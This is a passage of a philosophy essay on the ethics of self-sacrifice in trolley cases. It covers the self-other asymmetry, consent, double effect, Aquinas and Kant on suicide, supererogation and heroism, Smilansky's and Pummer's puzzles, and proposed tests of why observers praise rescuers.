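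We therefore need to consider a heavy man who wants someone to push him. We can't consider a man who throws himself off the bridge against his own will, because nobody can override his own will. If pushing a willing man is as acceptable as jumping, then consent is what matters. If it is still wrong, there may be something special about acting on oneself.

### The self-other asymmetry

Michael Stocker in 1976 and Michael Slote in 1984 argued that we are morally permitted to treat ourselves in ways we may not treat others. Philosophers call this the self-other asymmetry. In Slote's example, someone passes up a pleasure, or doesn't bother to avoid a pain, when nobody else is affected. This may be stupid, but it isn't immoral, whereas denying someone else a pleasure for no reason seems wrong.

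Portmore's *Consequentialism* illustrates the asymmetry with Abe, who is alone on a desert island and lets ants bite him when he could be collecting coconuts. Act consequentialism implies that Abe acts wrongly, because he could have produced more good by getting up. It also implies that I would be wrong to give you my last two aspirins if my headache were slightly worse than yours. This result is odd because, as Cholbi observes in *Must I Benefit Myself?*, the theory seems at first to fit the popular view of morality as selfless concern for others.

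Act consequentialism requires the heavy man in the footbridge case to jump, because his death would save five people, so the case doesn't reveal the theory's problem with self-sacrifice. Suppose instead that he is thirty and the only person on the track is eighty. If he jumps, he gives up far more life than he saves, so act consequentialism forbids it. Yet most of us would hesitate to say that he does anything wrong, even if we might deeply regret his choice.

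A utilitarian who counts satisfied desires instead of pleasures faces the same difficulty, as two cases in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (Sider 1993) show. In the first, Gallant wants to go to the cinema and would enjoy it, but he stays at home. That may be foolish, but it isn't wrong. In the second, Gallant wants to go just as much, but Goofus has the only ticket, which only Gallant can use, and spitefully tears it up. Goofus acts wrongly, although the same desire is frustrated in both cases.

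### Changing the sum

Sider tries to fit the asymmetry into utilitarianism. He first considers telling agents to ignore their own welfare, but they would then have to undergo great pain to spare someone else a minor inconvenience. He proposes instead that an act is wrong only if some alternative would produce both more total welfare and more welfare for people other than the agent. On this view, Gallant may stay at home because going out would benefit nobody else, and the thirty-year-old may jump because staying on the bridge would be worse for the man of eighty.

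Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, argues that Sider's attempt fails, and that no theory can include the asymmetry and still be recognisably act-utilitarian. Ashford (2001), in *A Response to Splawn*, replies that Sider does succeed in requiring agents to maximise everyone's welfare except their own, but agrees that his view misses some common intuitions about the asymmetry.

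Meacham, in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, gives an example inspired by Splawn. A parent can work overtime to buy a child a birthday present. Without overtime, the parent and child each have 10 units of welfare. After one week of overtime, the parent has 8 and the child 11, and after two weeks, the parent has 7 and the child 12. Meacham takes Sider's theory to permit only acts that are best overall or best for others. On this reading, the parent may work two weeks of overtime or none, but not one, which is absurd.

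Sider's own wording avoids this result, since neither alternative is better than one week of overtime both overall and for the child. But if the numbers changed slightly, so that two weeks would leave the parent with 7.9 and the child with 11.9, two weeks would be better in both respects and working one week would be wrong. Portmore has defended such verdicts on the ground that inefficient sacrifices are unreasonably selfish. Meacham answers that a parent who works overtime to buy a present doesn't act wrongly just because he could have made a more efficient sacrifice by selling a leg to pay for college. That seems right, at least when the better option would leave the parent much worse off.

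Sider's theory also demands too much. Portmore imagines a world of happy people in which a drug made from all of his blood would give everyone else a tiny pleasure. He would lose eight billion units of welfare, and the others would gain eight billion and one. On Sider's theory, he must die for a net gain of one unit. Portmore describes a revision, called Schefflerian utilitarianism, on which an act is wrong only if some alternative would be both better for others and better overall when the agent's own welfare counts, say, ten times. On this revision, he may keep his blood, and the heavy man may refuse to die to save five people.

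### Consent instead of self

Meacham thinks these theories are wrong to give the agent a special place. Suppose the overtime would burden both parents, and both are willing. If one parent may make a sacrifice for the child, two willing parents should be allowed to as well. But Sider's theory counts the second parent as one of the "others", so the overtime can be wrong if the parents' combined loss is greater than the child's gain. Or suppose a manager has to approve the overtime. The parent may ask for it, but the manager, who isn't making the sacrifice, must refuse. On the footbridge, the thirty-year-old would be allowed to jump for the man of eighty, but any onlooker who could easily hold him back would have to.

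Meacham's solution lets agents disregard losses to anyone who consents to them, whether or not that person is the agent. The person who bears the loss decides how much of it to accept, so a parent may agree to one week of overtime without agreeing to two. Consent counts only if it is informed, competent and uncoerced. If a dictator will kill you unless you agree to lose a hand, your agreement doesn't make it permissible for him to cut it off.

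The table compares these theories on the assumption that the onlooker loses nothing by intervening. Each life counts as one unit in the cases with five people.

| View | May the heavy man refuse to jump for five? | May he jump for the man of eighty? | Must an onlooker stop that jump? | May someone push him, unwilling, to save five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | No | No | Yes | Yes, and must |
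| Sider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and must |
| Schefflerian utilitarianism, as Portmore describes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and must |
| Meacham | No | Yes | No | Yes, and must |
| Common verdicts | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the four theories forbids the push. The three revised theories were designed to let people give up their own good, not to stop others from taking it. Meacham points out that his idea can also be used in a theory that treats rights as constraints and otherwise maximises welfare. In such a theory, the heavy man's consent would both waive his right not to be pushed and allow the agent to disregard his loss.

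Slote considered and rejected consent as an explanation of the asymmetry. He thought it more wrong to kill someone who irrationally asks to be killed than to kill oneself just as irrationally, even though the consent seems equal. Meacham takes Slote to mean someone too irrational to give competent consent, since the claim isn't plausible for milder irrationality. But then neither the person who asks to be killed nor the person who kills himself gives the kind of consent that counts. We would try to stop either death, and if we blame the suicidal man less than the killer, that may be because he was hardly responsible for his act.

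Lange, in *Other-Sacrificing Options*, quotes a 2008 passage in which Portmore says that an agent may not sacrifice someone's greater good for another person's lesser good, "even with her permission". The case of the two willing parents is a good reason to doubt this. Lange's own view suggests that consent isn't the only thing that matters either. He thinks Ann may do a small favour for a new colleague instead of a larger one for Beth, who has repeatedly been mean to her, even though Beth hasn't agreed to this. But Ann is only choosing whom to help, and nothing in the example suggests that she may push Beth in front of a trolley.

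### Whether the soldier intends to die

If the doctrine of double effect forbids pushing the heavy man because his death is a means of saving the five, it seems to forbid him from jumping too. The same problem arises for Urmson's soldier, who throws himself on a grenade.

Defenders of the doctrine usually say that the soldier intends only to block the blast and merely foresees that he will die. If the grenade turned out to be a dud, or his body armour saved him, he would have everything he wanted, whereas a man who covered a grenade in order to die would be disappointed. But the soldier's reluctance to die doesn't show that his death is merely foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) points out that people can cause harm regretfully, and only for the sake of a good end, and still cause it as a means. The doctrine also requires agents to minimise the harm, so it wouldn't excuse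 a soldier who could just as easily have kicked the grenade into an empty trench.

The more serious difficulty is the problem of closeness. The man who pushes can also say that he intends only to stop the trolley, so if we describe intentions narrowly enough to excuse the soldier, we excuse the push as well. If we instead say that being crushed by a trolley is too close to dying for anyone to intend one without the other, the same seems true of absorbing a blast with one's body. Double effect therefore can't distinguish jumping from pushing unless we also consider whose life is lost or whether that person consents.

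Quinn's version handles this case better. Quinn objected to direct agency because it treats the victim as available for the agent's purposes. The soldier seems to exercise direct agency against himself, since he deliberately involves his own body in a plan that harms him. But he makes no offensive presumption about anyone, because he is offering his own body for a purpose he has chosen.

### Self-sacrifice and suicide

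In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas gives three reasons why suicide is wrong. It goes against the love a person naturally has for himself, it injures his community, and it makes a decision that belongs to God, who gave him life. On this view, a person's consent to his own death can't make it permissible, because his life isn't entirely his to give away.

The soldier might still escape the charge of suicide if he doesn't intend to die. Aquinas reasoned this way about killing an attacker in self-defence, but not about Samson, who pulled down a building on himself and his enemies. Following Augustine, he excused Samson only because the Holy Spirit had secretly commanded the act. This suggests he would not have thought it enough for the heavy man to say that he only wanted to stop the trolley.

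Kant also denies that a person may do whatever he likes with his own life. He holds that we must treat humanity, whether "in your own person" or in anyone else's, as an end and never merely as a means. Mahon (2021) explains in *Murderer At The Switch* that, for Kant, someone who kills himself to escape suffering uses himself merely as a means of keeping his life tolerable until it ends. Kant calls this murdering oneself, and on Mahon's reading he allows no exceptions and doesn't think anyone can validly consent to it.

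Another Kant scholar, Paul Guyer, thinks Kant's principle might permit or even require a person to freely sacrifice himself to save many others, because each of them is also an instance of humanity. Mahon replies that Kant never permits us to sacrifice humanity to preserve more of it. If Mahon is right, jumping and pushing someone else may both be wrong for much the same reason.

However, Kant's argument about suicide concerns a man who dies for his own comfort, which the heavy man doesn't do. Kant seems to have found such cases difficult. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he asks whether Curtius murdered himself when, according to legend, he saved Rome by riding his horse into a chasm that had opened in the Forum. Kant also asks about a man who had been bitten by a mad dog and killed himself so that he wouldn't harm anyone else. He leaves both questions unanswered. Mahon notes that these are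 questions about which acts count as suicide, not about whether suicide is ever permissible.

The man with rabies shows why intention is a poor way to separate self-sacrifice from suicide. He intends to die, because his plan would fail if he survived, whereas the soldier's plan could succeed without his death. Double effect therefore classifies the two cases differently. Yet both men die to protect other people, and it seems strange to condemn one and honour the other for that difference. If "suicide" just means intentionally killing oneself, the man with rabies commits suicide, and perhaps the soldier does too, but that doesn't tell us whether either acts wrongly. Whether a man treats his life as worthless, or as a mere tool of his own comfort, depends more on why he dies than on whether his plan required his death.

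### Jumping and giving away a life preserver

A man who jumps in front of a trolley does harm to himself. A man in deep water who leaves a drifting life preserver for someone behind him only allows himself to drown. If the doctrine of doing and allowing applied to harm to oneself, jumping would need a stronger justification than leaving the life preserver.

To test whether the constraint on killing others also applies to killing oneself, suppose that only one person needs saving, and that he and his rescuer are the same age. If there were five, saving them might be enough to justify either killing oneself or letting oneself die. Nobody may kill one stranger to save another. If the same constraint applied to killing oneself, the heavy man would be forbidden to jump to save one person, while the swimmer would be free to let himself drown to save one. But it is hard to see why only one of them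 should be allowed to give his life. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the swimmer is already holding the preserver when he gives it up, even though the tests disagree about whether he then does harm or allows it.

The two cases also differ under double effect, because the heavy man needs his body to be in the way, while the swimmer needs only to go without the preserver and would be glad to find another. Yet they seem morally alike. We should expect this if, as Quinn and Woollard think, the constraint against doing harm protects each person's say over his own body, because neither man is intruding on anyone. Someone who agrees with Aquinas may still see an important difference between killing oneself and accepting death, but needs a reason that doesn't depend on protecting the victim from other people.

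The distinction between doing and allowing harm may matter even when the victim is someone else who consents. Meacham discusses a drowning man who consents to being left, though you could rescue him without sacrificing anything. Meacham finds it hard to imagine such a man being informed and competent, but the more convincing he makes that part of the story, the more acceptable it seems to let the man drown. Holding the man's head under water at his request would trouble most people much more. This may be because the distinction still matters, or because we want to be surer of someone's consent before we kill him than before we let him die.

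### A man who asks to be pushed

Suppose the heavy man sees the trolley and wants to jump, but has a bad knee and can't get over the railing. He asks the agent to push him. In this missing case, the heavy man is as willing as if he had jumped, but someone else kills him.

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt compare pinching one's own arm to pinching someone else's with permission, since neither violates a right. On their view, when the heavy man asks to be pushed, he waives the same right he would have waived by jumping. If he understands what will happen and nobody is threatening him, pushing him seems permissible. Some people will still feel that they couldn't push him, even though they would be helping him carry out his own decision.

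*Euthanasia and Consensual Harm* notes that in many legal systems suicide isn't a crime, but helping someone to die or killing him at his request is. Such laws don't show that killing a willing person is always wrong, since a legislature may have passed them out of worry that vulnerable people will be pressured or that killers will lie about what their victims wanted. The agent on the footbridge has similar reasons to be careful, because he has only a few seconds to judge whether a stranger's consent is serious and can't undo a mistake.

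Consent isn't enough by itself either. If the track were empty, it would be wrong to push the heavy man just because he asked. His consent removes his own complaint, but it doesn't remove any complaint his children might have, and it doesn't give the agent a reason to kill him. Saving the five people on the track is a reason, but the push is wrong in the original case, where he hasn't consented, because that reason doesn't entitle the agent to decide for him.

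### A man who would have volunteered

Suppose the workman on the spur is wearing headphones and hasn't noticed the trolley. The bystander knows him well and is sure the workman would give his life for the five. As Mahon recalls, Thomson thought in 1985 that the bystander might wrong the workman because the workman "did not volunteer his life" and the bystander volunteers it for him. Does it matter that the workman would have volunteered if asked?

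Meacham distinguishes actual consent from ideal consent, which is the consent a person would give if he were informed, competent and free from coercion. In his example, a member of an isolated tribe is bleeding to death and refuses a needle because he doesn't know what a transfusion is, though he would agree if he understood. Most people feel torn about whether to treat him as consenting, and Meacham leaves both accounts open.

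The case for relying on ideal consent seems weaker for the workman than for the patient. The needle will save the patient's own life, and he would presumably be grateful afterwards, whereas the trolley will kill the workman for the sake of others. A generous man who would give me money if I asked hasn't yet given me any, so I can't take it from his wallet. If it were enough that someone would have volunteered, generous people would also lose protection that selfish people kept. With one workman on each of two spurs, the bystander would have to pick out the kinder one and kill him without asking.

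If one of the workmen saw the trolley and shouted to the bystander to send it his way, the bystander should choose him over the unwilling man, even if it would have been permissible to turn the trolley onto either of them without the shout. And if Thomson was right in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto an unwilling man, the shout may make it permissible to turn it onto the man who shouted. If the bystander can't ask a workman, the fact that the workman would have consented doesn't replace actual consent. It still has some weight, because it gives the bystander less reason to think that he is acting against the workman's will.

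### Sending the trolley back

The heavy man may certainly resist if someone tries to push him without his consent. The workman's position is less clear, because many people think the bystander may turn the trolley onto him. Kamm thinks the workman may still send it back, even if the person who turned it was a driver with a duty to do so. She takes this as a sign that he has no duty to consent to being hit, and that the driver's duty doesn't create one.

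Two people can both be permitted to try to defeat each other, just as each of two firms may try to take the other's customers. Kamm contrasts the workman, who has no duty to die, with a conscript, who has a duty to serve and so ordinarily may not resist a fair draft.

The difficulty is that if the workman sends the trolley back along the main track, he kills five people to save himself. A man alone on the main track may not save himself by turning the trolley onto even one other person, so why may the workman turn it onto five?

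One answer is that the workman is only undoing what the bystander did to him. The trolley was already heading for the five, and he returns it to its course. This helps explain why he has a better case than the man on the main track, who would be passing his own bad luck to someone else. But the five haven't done anything to the workman, and they are safe until he acts. If saving their lives justified turning the trolley onto him, it isn't obvious that saving his own life justifies turning it back.

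Kamm also allows the workman to send the trolley toward the driver who turned it. This seems easier to defend, since the driver chose to endanger him and only one person will die. It would be easier still to defend the workman's derailing the trolley on an empty stretch of track, or jumping out of its way if he could.

A workman who had shouted to the bystander to turn the trolley toward him might lose his nerve as it approached. He could withdraw his consent while there was still time to stop the trolley harmlessly, just as the heavy man could change his mind before he jumped. But if he can save himself only by sending it back toward the five, he has a weaker case for doing so than a workman who never agreed, because the bystander did only what he asked.

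## Why self-sacrifice is called heroic

The heavy man exercises authority over his own life whether he jumps from the footbridge or stays where he is, but people admire him only for jumping. To explain why, we have to judge the man as well as his act, which is surprisingly hard to do with the usual categories of moral judgement.

### Urmson's soldier

Urmson used the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades to argue against the traditional division of acts into duties, wrongs and indifferent acts. The soldier's act is plainly good, so under this division it would have to be a duty. But nobody could blame him for diving out of the way, and Archer finds a second reason in Urmson's essay to deny that the act was a duty. Other people may demand that we do our duty, but the soldier's comrades could not reasonably have demanded that he cover the grenade. Urmson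 therefore needed a fourth class for acts that are good to do but not bad to omit.

Suppose the soldier isn't terrified. He sees the grenade, thinks calmly of the years ahead of him, and steps behind a wall. He has no excuse, but few of us would say he needs one. This counts against the view that the soldier has a duty to sacrifice himself and that terror excuses anyone who fails in it.

Urmson's fourth class includes much more than heroic acts. Weigel (2023) points out in *Supererogatory Duties and Caregiver Heroic Testimony* that complimenting a friend's jacket is good to do and not bad to leave undone. But nobody would call the compliment heroic, because it doesn't require the enormous sacrifice that the soldier's act does.

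### If it is best, why is it not required?

The fourth class leads to the paradox of supererogation. If jumping is morally the best thing the heavy man can do, he seems to have most moral reason to jump, and so it seems that he ought to. But if he ought to jump, he isn't free to stay on the bridge, so jumping can't go beyond his duty.

Some people accept this conclusion. The medieval Church taught that Jesus and the saints had done more than their own salvation required, and that it could use their surplus merit to remit other people's sins. Luther and Calvin answered that nobody, not even a saint, can do everything God requires, let alone more. *Can you really do more than what duty requires?* (Crisp 2022) gives a secular version of their view. It starts from people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, whom hardly anyone would blame for not giving more. Crisp thinks that low standards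 we can easily exceed have caused a great deal of suffering. That is a good reason to suspect that our duties are larger than we like to believe, but the bystander could have much larger duties than he thinks without being required to die.

Philosophers who want to keep the fourth class must deny that we always have to do what is best. The most popular proposal is that a moral reason to act does not become a duty if acting would require a large enough sacrifice from the agent. This is the prerogative again. If the soldier could have smothered the grenade without any risk, he would have had a duty to do it.

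Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons propose instead that some moral reasons count in favour of an act without ever being able to require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about "ought". "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, whereas "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may mean that you have to. Horgan and Timmons's proposal works well for compliments and small favours but badly for trolley cases, because the need to save five lives can require an act, and would require the bystander to give up a toenail.

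Michael Ferry argues that our duties depend on what it would be good to hold people to, not on which act is best. Claire Benn adds that people who face excessive demands may end up doing less. Both points may be true, but they make the bystander's permission not to sacrifice himself depend on how other people respond to criticism. If a strict public rule led more people to sacrifice themselves, he would apparently have to die. Archer doesn't think the agent's sacrifice explains why every supererogatory act goes beyond duty, but he thinks this explanation fits heroic acts best, and that seems right for the trolley cases.

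### The driver who only does his duty

Suppose Thomson is right that a driver whose brakes have failed must steer into a wall and die rather than run down five people. Then a driver who does this is only doing his duty, while a bystander who turns the trolley onto himself does far more than his duty. Yet both die to save the same number of people, and it would be strange to call only the bystander a hero.

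Urmson allowed that someone can be a hero by doing their duty. One of his examples is a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city after most other doctors have fled. The doctor has a duty to stay, but most people in his position would be too frightened. A reply to Urmson, also called *Saints and Heroes*, attributes a narrower usage to him, in which a hero goes beyond duty, either by mastering natural fear or effortlessly. On that usage, a fearless bystander who sacrifices himself is a hero, but a terrified driver who does the same isn't. Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, finds that accounts of heroism don't seem to converge, so we shouldn't expect the word to settle much.

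The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the merit an act has when it exceeds what the agent owed from the praise we give a person for how he met a challenge. The bystander earns both. The driver earns praise because he did something terrifying when he could have taken his hands off the wheel, but he gave the five only what he owed them. The bystander is therefore owed gratitude for a gift, while the driver's widow could not complain if the five saw his death as no more than he owed them.

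Weigel goes further for people whose duties demand great sacrifices, such as nurses who worked without proper protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic and people who look after relatives with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She argues that they do their duty and, because their sacrifices are so great, also do something supererogatory. To make these claims consistent, she adopts Dale Dorsey's definition, on which an act is supererogatory if it is especially good compared with what the agent may do all things considered, once the agent's own interests count alongside morality. A nurse might then have a moral duty to stay but still be permitted, all things considered, to go home.

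This is attractive for the nurse but much less so for the driver. To call his death supererogatory in Dorsey's sense, we would have to say that he was permitted, all things considered, to save himself and run down five people. It seems better to keep "supererogatory" for acts beyond duty, and to let "heroic" cover duties so demanding that most people would fail to fulfil them.

### Heroes who say they had no choice

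In 2007 a stranger fell from a subway platform in New York, and Wesley Autrey jumped down after him. Autrey got them both into a gap in the tracks, and the train stopped above them. He said afterwards that he just saw someone who needed help and did what he felt was right. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape from the Nazis and suffered severe beatings from the Gestapo, denied that he had been extraordinarily good: "I did my duty. That is all."

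Such remarks are common. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had risked their lives for others during the Holocaust, and found that they typically regarded helping as an obligation. Spectators think these acts were optional, while the people who performed them say they weren't. Archer describes four ways to respond:

- The heroes are right, and everyone has a duty to act as they did. Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay argue that people of such good character probably understand morality better than onlookers do.
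- The heroes are mistaken or modest. Archer and Michael Ridge think that heroes identify so closely with their moral aims that they misclassify what they do.
- The heroes aren't talking about duty. They mean that, being who they are, they could not have done anything else, which Bernard Williams called moral incapacity.
- Both sides are right, because heroes have duties that other people lack.

Heroes rarely blame people who stood by, which is hard to reconcile with the first response. If Weidner thought everyone had the same duty, he should have thought most of his neighbours had failed to do it. Modesty isn't a promising explanation either, since it implies that hundreds of admirable people misled their interviewers.

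Some of the testimony needs no special explanation. Daniel Inouye, an American officer, refused evacuation and kept directing his troops after a grenade had shattered his arm. He spoke of "my job, my obligation and my mission". He was a soldier under orders, so he may have been right that it was his duty, and his case is closer to the driver's than to the bystander's. Nurses may also have their own reason to reject being called heroes. Weigel borrows from Beth DeVolder the idea of compulsory heroism, in which people praise someone for doing her duty and so distract attention from the conditions that made doing it such a sacrifice. For example, a tram company that had neglected its brakes would benefit from calling the driver a hero, because the praise would distract people from its neglect.

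The remaining testimony often fits moral incapacity well. Raoul Wallenberg, who saved Jews in Hungary, said he could never go back to Stockholm without knowing he had done everything in his power. Other rescuers said they could not stand by. However, this reading requires taking Weidner's word "duty" loosely. All of the testimony also comes from people who lived long enough to be asked, so we don't know whether a man who dies throwing himself on a grenade thinks he has to.

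### Whether better people have stricter duties

A new version of the fourth response appears in Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*. One of its heroes is Otto Springer, who saved over a hundred Jews, was sent to a concentration camp for it, and later said he had felt he had to do it. Arridge argues that Springer was right about himself, and that ordinary people are also right to think that they would have been free to refuse. The argument has three premises:

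- A selfless person cares less about some part of his own well-being the stronger the moral reasons against pursuing it.
- The less a person cares about some part of his well-being, the weaker his self-interested reason to protect it.
- A costly good act is optional only if the agent's self-interested reasons are strong enough to stop his moral reasons from making it a duty.

In Arridge's example, two people on their way to buy a snack pass a homeless person outside the shop. They want the snack equally, but one of them sees her want as less important because of the homeless person's need. This gives her a weaker reason to keep her change. That reason may be too weak to make giving optional, in which case she has to give but the more selfish person doesn't.

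Arridge uses no numbers, but Scheffler's multiplier shows how the argument would apply to the bystander in Three Options. If he counts his own life as equal to 100 others, he is permitted to let the five die, but if he is so selfless that he counts it as equal to only four, he must turn the trolley onto himself.

One worry is that a man could escape all his duties by caring enormously about himself. Arridge replies that caring can strengthen a reason only up to a limit. Blame is harder to deal with. Suppose Springer had turned away the next family after saving a hundred people. On this view he might have done wrong, while a neighbour who never helped anybody had not. Arridge accepts this, but adds that only people as good as Springer would have the standing to blame him. That would rule out blame from the neighbour, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that Springer is the one who did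 wrong.

The second premise also seems doubtful where someone's life is at stake. A bystander who doesn't care whether he lives has as many years to lose as anyone else. Arridge suggests that depression hides what people care about rather than changing it, so a depressed man would be no more obliged to give up his life than a cheerful one. But a man who isn't depressed can be taught from childhood that he matters less than others, and his low opinion of himself is a poor reason to require his death. Moral incapacity explains most of what heroes say without implying that such a man must sacrifice himself.

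### One life for one stranger

Admiration for heroes may even be a reason against their heroic acts. In *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, Smilansky (2021) considers a woman who gives her life to save one stranger. She has a good life, no young children who depend on her, and no special responsibility for the stranger.

Smilansky starts from the premise that some sacrifices are mistakes. It would be a mistake to run into a burning house for a hamster, or for a good person to die saving a hateful bully, because the rescuer is worth more than what she saves. But dying for a stranger makes anyone a rare and exceptionally admirable person, and so worth more than the ordinary person she saves. Her sacrifice therefore looks like a mistake too, precisely because it is so admirable.

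Smilansky answers the objection that all human lives have equal worth by arguing that equal worth can't explain why it is a mistake to die for the bully. One could reply that the bully has fallen below some minimum of decency and that everyone above it is worth saving, but Smilansky thinks this still ignores what the world loses when a hero dies.

A better objection compares her sacrifice with what would have happened if she had held back. Smilansky assumes that most of her extra value comes from the act itself. If so, when she stays on the shore, an ordinary woman survives and an ordinary man drowns. If she swims out and drowns saving him, one ordinary person still survives and someone has also done something heroic, so her sacrifice loses nothing that she could have preserved by staying.

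Smilansky supports the puzzle with what he calls the Test of Hope. Suppose we know that either the rescuer or the stranger has drowned, but not which. He thinks we would hope that the rescuer was the survivor. Perhaps we would, but by then she has already swum out and become a hero, so our hope doesn't show whether she should have gone in.

The puzzle is more serious for someone who is already a hero. A woman who once risked her life to save a drowning child already has her extra value when she sees a second person in the water, and she can preserve it by staying on the shore. Smilansky says she should arguably let the second person drown, though he admits that this seems absurd at first.

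Smilansky believes his argument extends to rescues of more than one person, but he doesn't develop this claim, and he grants that risking death for 30 people seems easier to justify. The argument is already much weaker when there are five people on the track. If an ordinary life has a value of 1 and a hero's life has a value of *h*, a hero's death for one stranger loses value if *h* is greater than 1, but her death for five loses value only if *h* is greater than 5. Many people might save a hero before an ordinary man if they could save only one, but far fewer would save her before five ordinary people. The heavy man can therefore jump without making the mistake Smilansky describes, even if he has survived an earlier attempt to sacrifice himself for others.

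### Saving one when one could save two

A hero can also act wrongly by saving fewer people than the same sacrifice could have saved. The philosopher Joe Horton raised this problem in 2017, and Pummer (2019) illustrates it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* with a case in which two children are about to die. A rescuer can do nothing, lose both arms to save one child, or lose both arms to save both children.

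He may do nothing, because losing both arms is too much to require of him. It seems wrong to save only one child, because he could save the other without losing anything more. But if doing nothing is permitted and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that he should save neither rather than only one. If he dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other, then apparently he should keep his arms and let both die.

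Horton's solution depends on what the rescuer is willing to do. If he is willing to give up his arms for one child, he can't use losing them as a reason not to save two, so he must save both. If he won't save both, he should at least save one. Pummer points out that, on this view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond his duty, because anyone who makes one was willing to make it, and so had a duty to. Urmson's soldier would have had a duty to cover the grenade simply because he was brave enough to do it.

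Pummer also imagines two people who both keep their arms. One was willing to give them up but loved them too much to do it, and the other never considered it. Horton's view implies that only the willing one did wrong, which seems unfair.

Pummer thinks the mistake lies in the step from "doing nothing is permitted and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". That kind of step often works. For example, you may say something nice or say nothing, but you may not say something nasty, so you should keep quiet if you aren't going to be nice. The step fails in a more extreme case. You can press a button that will save a hundred children, but you will fall into a pit of red-hot coals and die. A second button has the same result, except that it also saves another child's foot. You may refuse to press either. It seems wrong to press the first, because saving the foot as well would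 require no further sacrifice. But it would be absurd to say that you must let the hundred children die if you aren't going to save the foot.

Pummer therefore holds that the rescuer has a conditional permission to save one child if he isn't going to save both. The table shows how this works.

| What the rescuer does | Children saved | Arms lost | Is it permitted? | Is it permitted if he isn't going to save both? |
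|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Saves one | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Saves both | 2 | 2 | Yes | Does not apply |

If the rescuer can save up to three children, he should save all three or none, but if he won't save all three, he should save two or none. Pummer applies the same reasoning when the groups don't overlap. If the rescuer can give his arms to save either one child or five others, he should save the five or nobody, even though the one child, whom he could have saved, dies either way.

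Gordon-Solmon's (2020) explanation of why it is wrong to save only one child does not rely on what the rescuer is willing to do. In this case, the rescuer's prerogative protects only her interest in keeping her arms. Once she gives them up, she has no justification for leaving the second child.

The heavy man could face the same choice. Suppose the five workmen are spread out along the track, and he can jump from either of two bridges. Jumping from the first would stop the trolley before it reaches anyone, while jumping from the second would save only the last man. He needn't jump, but if he is going to, he should use the first bridge. If he refuses to use it because he hates one of the other four, he may still jump from the second, and the last man would have good reason to hope he does.

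However, conditional permission doesn't justify turning the trolley onto the workman in Three Options. If Thomson is right, turning it is wrong because of what it does to the workman, so it is still wrong even if the bystander isn't going to die in the workman's place.

Pummer's view seems to make a wrong act morally better than a permitted one, since saving one child is better than saving none. In *Better but Wrong*, Faraci (2025) discusses Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler's claim that permissible acts are always morally better than impermissible ones, and argues that some of the apparent conflicts with it arise only if one accepts further theoretical commitments. Anyone who still accepts their claim has to say that a man who gives both arms to save a child does something morally worse than a man who walks past.

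### Heroes who lose nothing

If heroic acts are optional because they require a large sacrifice, then heroes must lose a lot by performing them. But many of the rescuers the Oliners interviewed said they could not have forgiven themselves for doing nothing, and many reported a strong inner satisfaction from helping. Archer notes that these rescuers may have lost much less than observers assume, or even nothing overall. If so, either their acts were duties, or something other than sacrifice made them optional.

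A bystander who is about to be run over gains little from satisfaction. But suppose he is so conscientious that guilt over letting the five die would make the rest of his life not worth living. Then he loses no well-being by turning the trolley onto himself. It would be perverse to conclude that he must die because he has a conscience, while a man who would soon forget the five may live.

One way to avoid this is to count only what a person has to give up, such as his arms or his life, and ignore how he would feel about keeping it. Archer himself suggests that morality makes some acts optional so that people have room to develop their own projects. On either account, the conscientious bystander may choose not to sacrifice himself, even if his conscience would trouble him afterwards.

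When a rescuer gives up nothing, we usually conclude that he had a duty to help. A man who throws a spare life preserver to five drowning people saves as many lives as the heavy man who jumps in front of the trolley. But we wouldn't call the man who threw the life preserver a hero, and we would be appalled if he had kept it.

### Blaming someone who refuses

If the bystander has no duty to die, we can't blame him for violating one, but we might still be able to criticise him. Some philosophers believe in suberogatory acts, which *Heroes and Jerks* defines as morally bad but not morally wrong. If there are such acts, perhaps letting five people die to save oneself is one of them.

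The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the class of acts that are bad but morally permitted contains anything important. It gives the example of someone who lingers at a restaurant table while other people wait, which is inconsiderate, and says it is hard to think of a villainous act that morality permits. Refusing to die for strangers is unlike lingering at the table, because it isn't a small rudeness and a good person might refuse with great regret.

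We can still criticise the attitude behind a permissible refusal. A bystander who looks for another way to stop the trolley, finds none, and can't bring himself to die has only failed to be a hero. Another might refuse just as permissibly but feel nothing for the five. If he would also have refused to give up a toenail for them, he has a serious fault, though we can't tell this from what he did at the switch.

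If Thomson is right that a driver has a duty to steer into the wall, we may blame him for refusing and running down the five, though we might blame him less if he was terrified. The oddest case is the rescuer who gives up his arms to save one child and leaves the other because he dislikes her. Her parents may blame him for leaving her, although they could not blame a passer-by who kept his arms and let both children die.

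## What makes observers praise a sacrifice

Psychologists have considered three explanations of why observers praise a sacrifice. When the heavy man jumps from the footbridge to save five strangers, observers may praise him because he loses his life, because jumping shows how much he cares about the strangers, or because he goes so far beyond his duty.

Most heroic rescues have all three features, so we can't tell which explanation is right just from people's praise of heroes. To test the explanations, we need to compare pairs of rescuers who differ in only one respect. In each pair below, each rescuer saves five people.

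| How the two rescuers differ | If observers reward cost | If observers reward motive | If observers reward going beyond duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw a switch they believe is safe, but a hidden fault electrocutes one of them | More praise for the one who dies | Equal praise | Equal praise |
| Both jump in front of the trolley and die, one out of concern for the five and the other to become famous | Equal praise | More praise for the one who cared | Equal praise |
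| Both turn the trolley onto themselves for the same reason, but one is a bystander and the other is a driver with a duty to do it | Equal praise | Equal praise | More praise for the bystander |

The experiments below are less tidy than this, but several come close to one of these comparisons.

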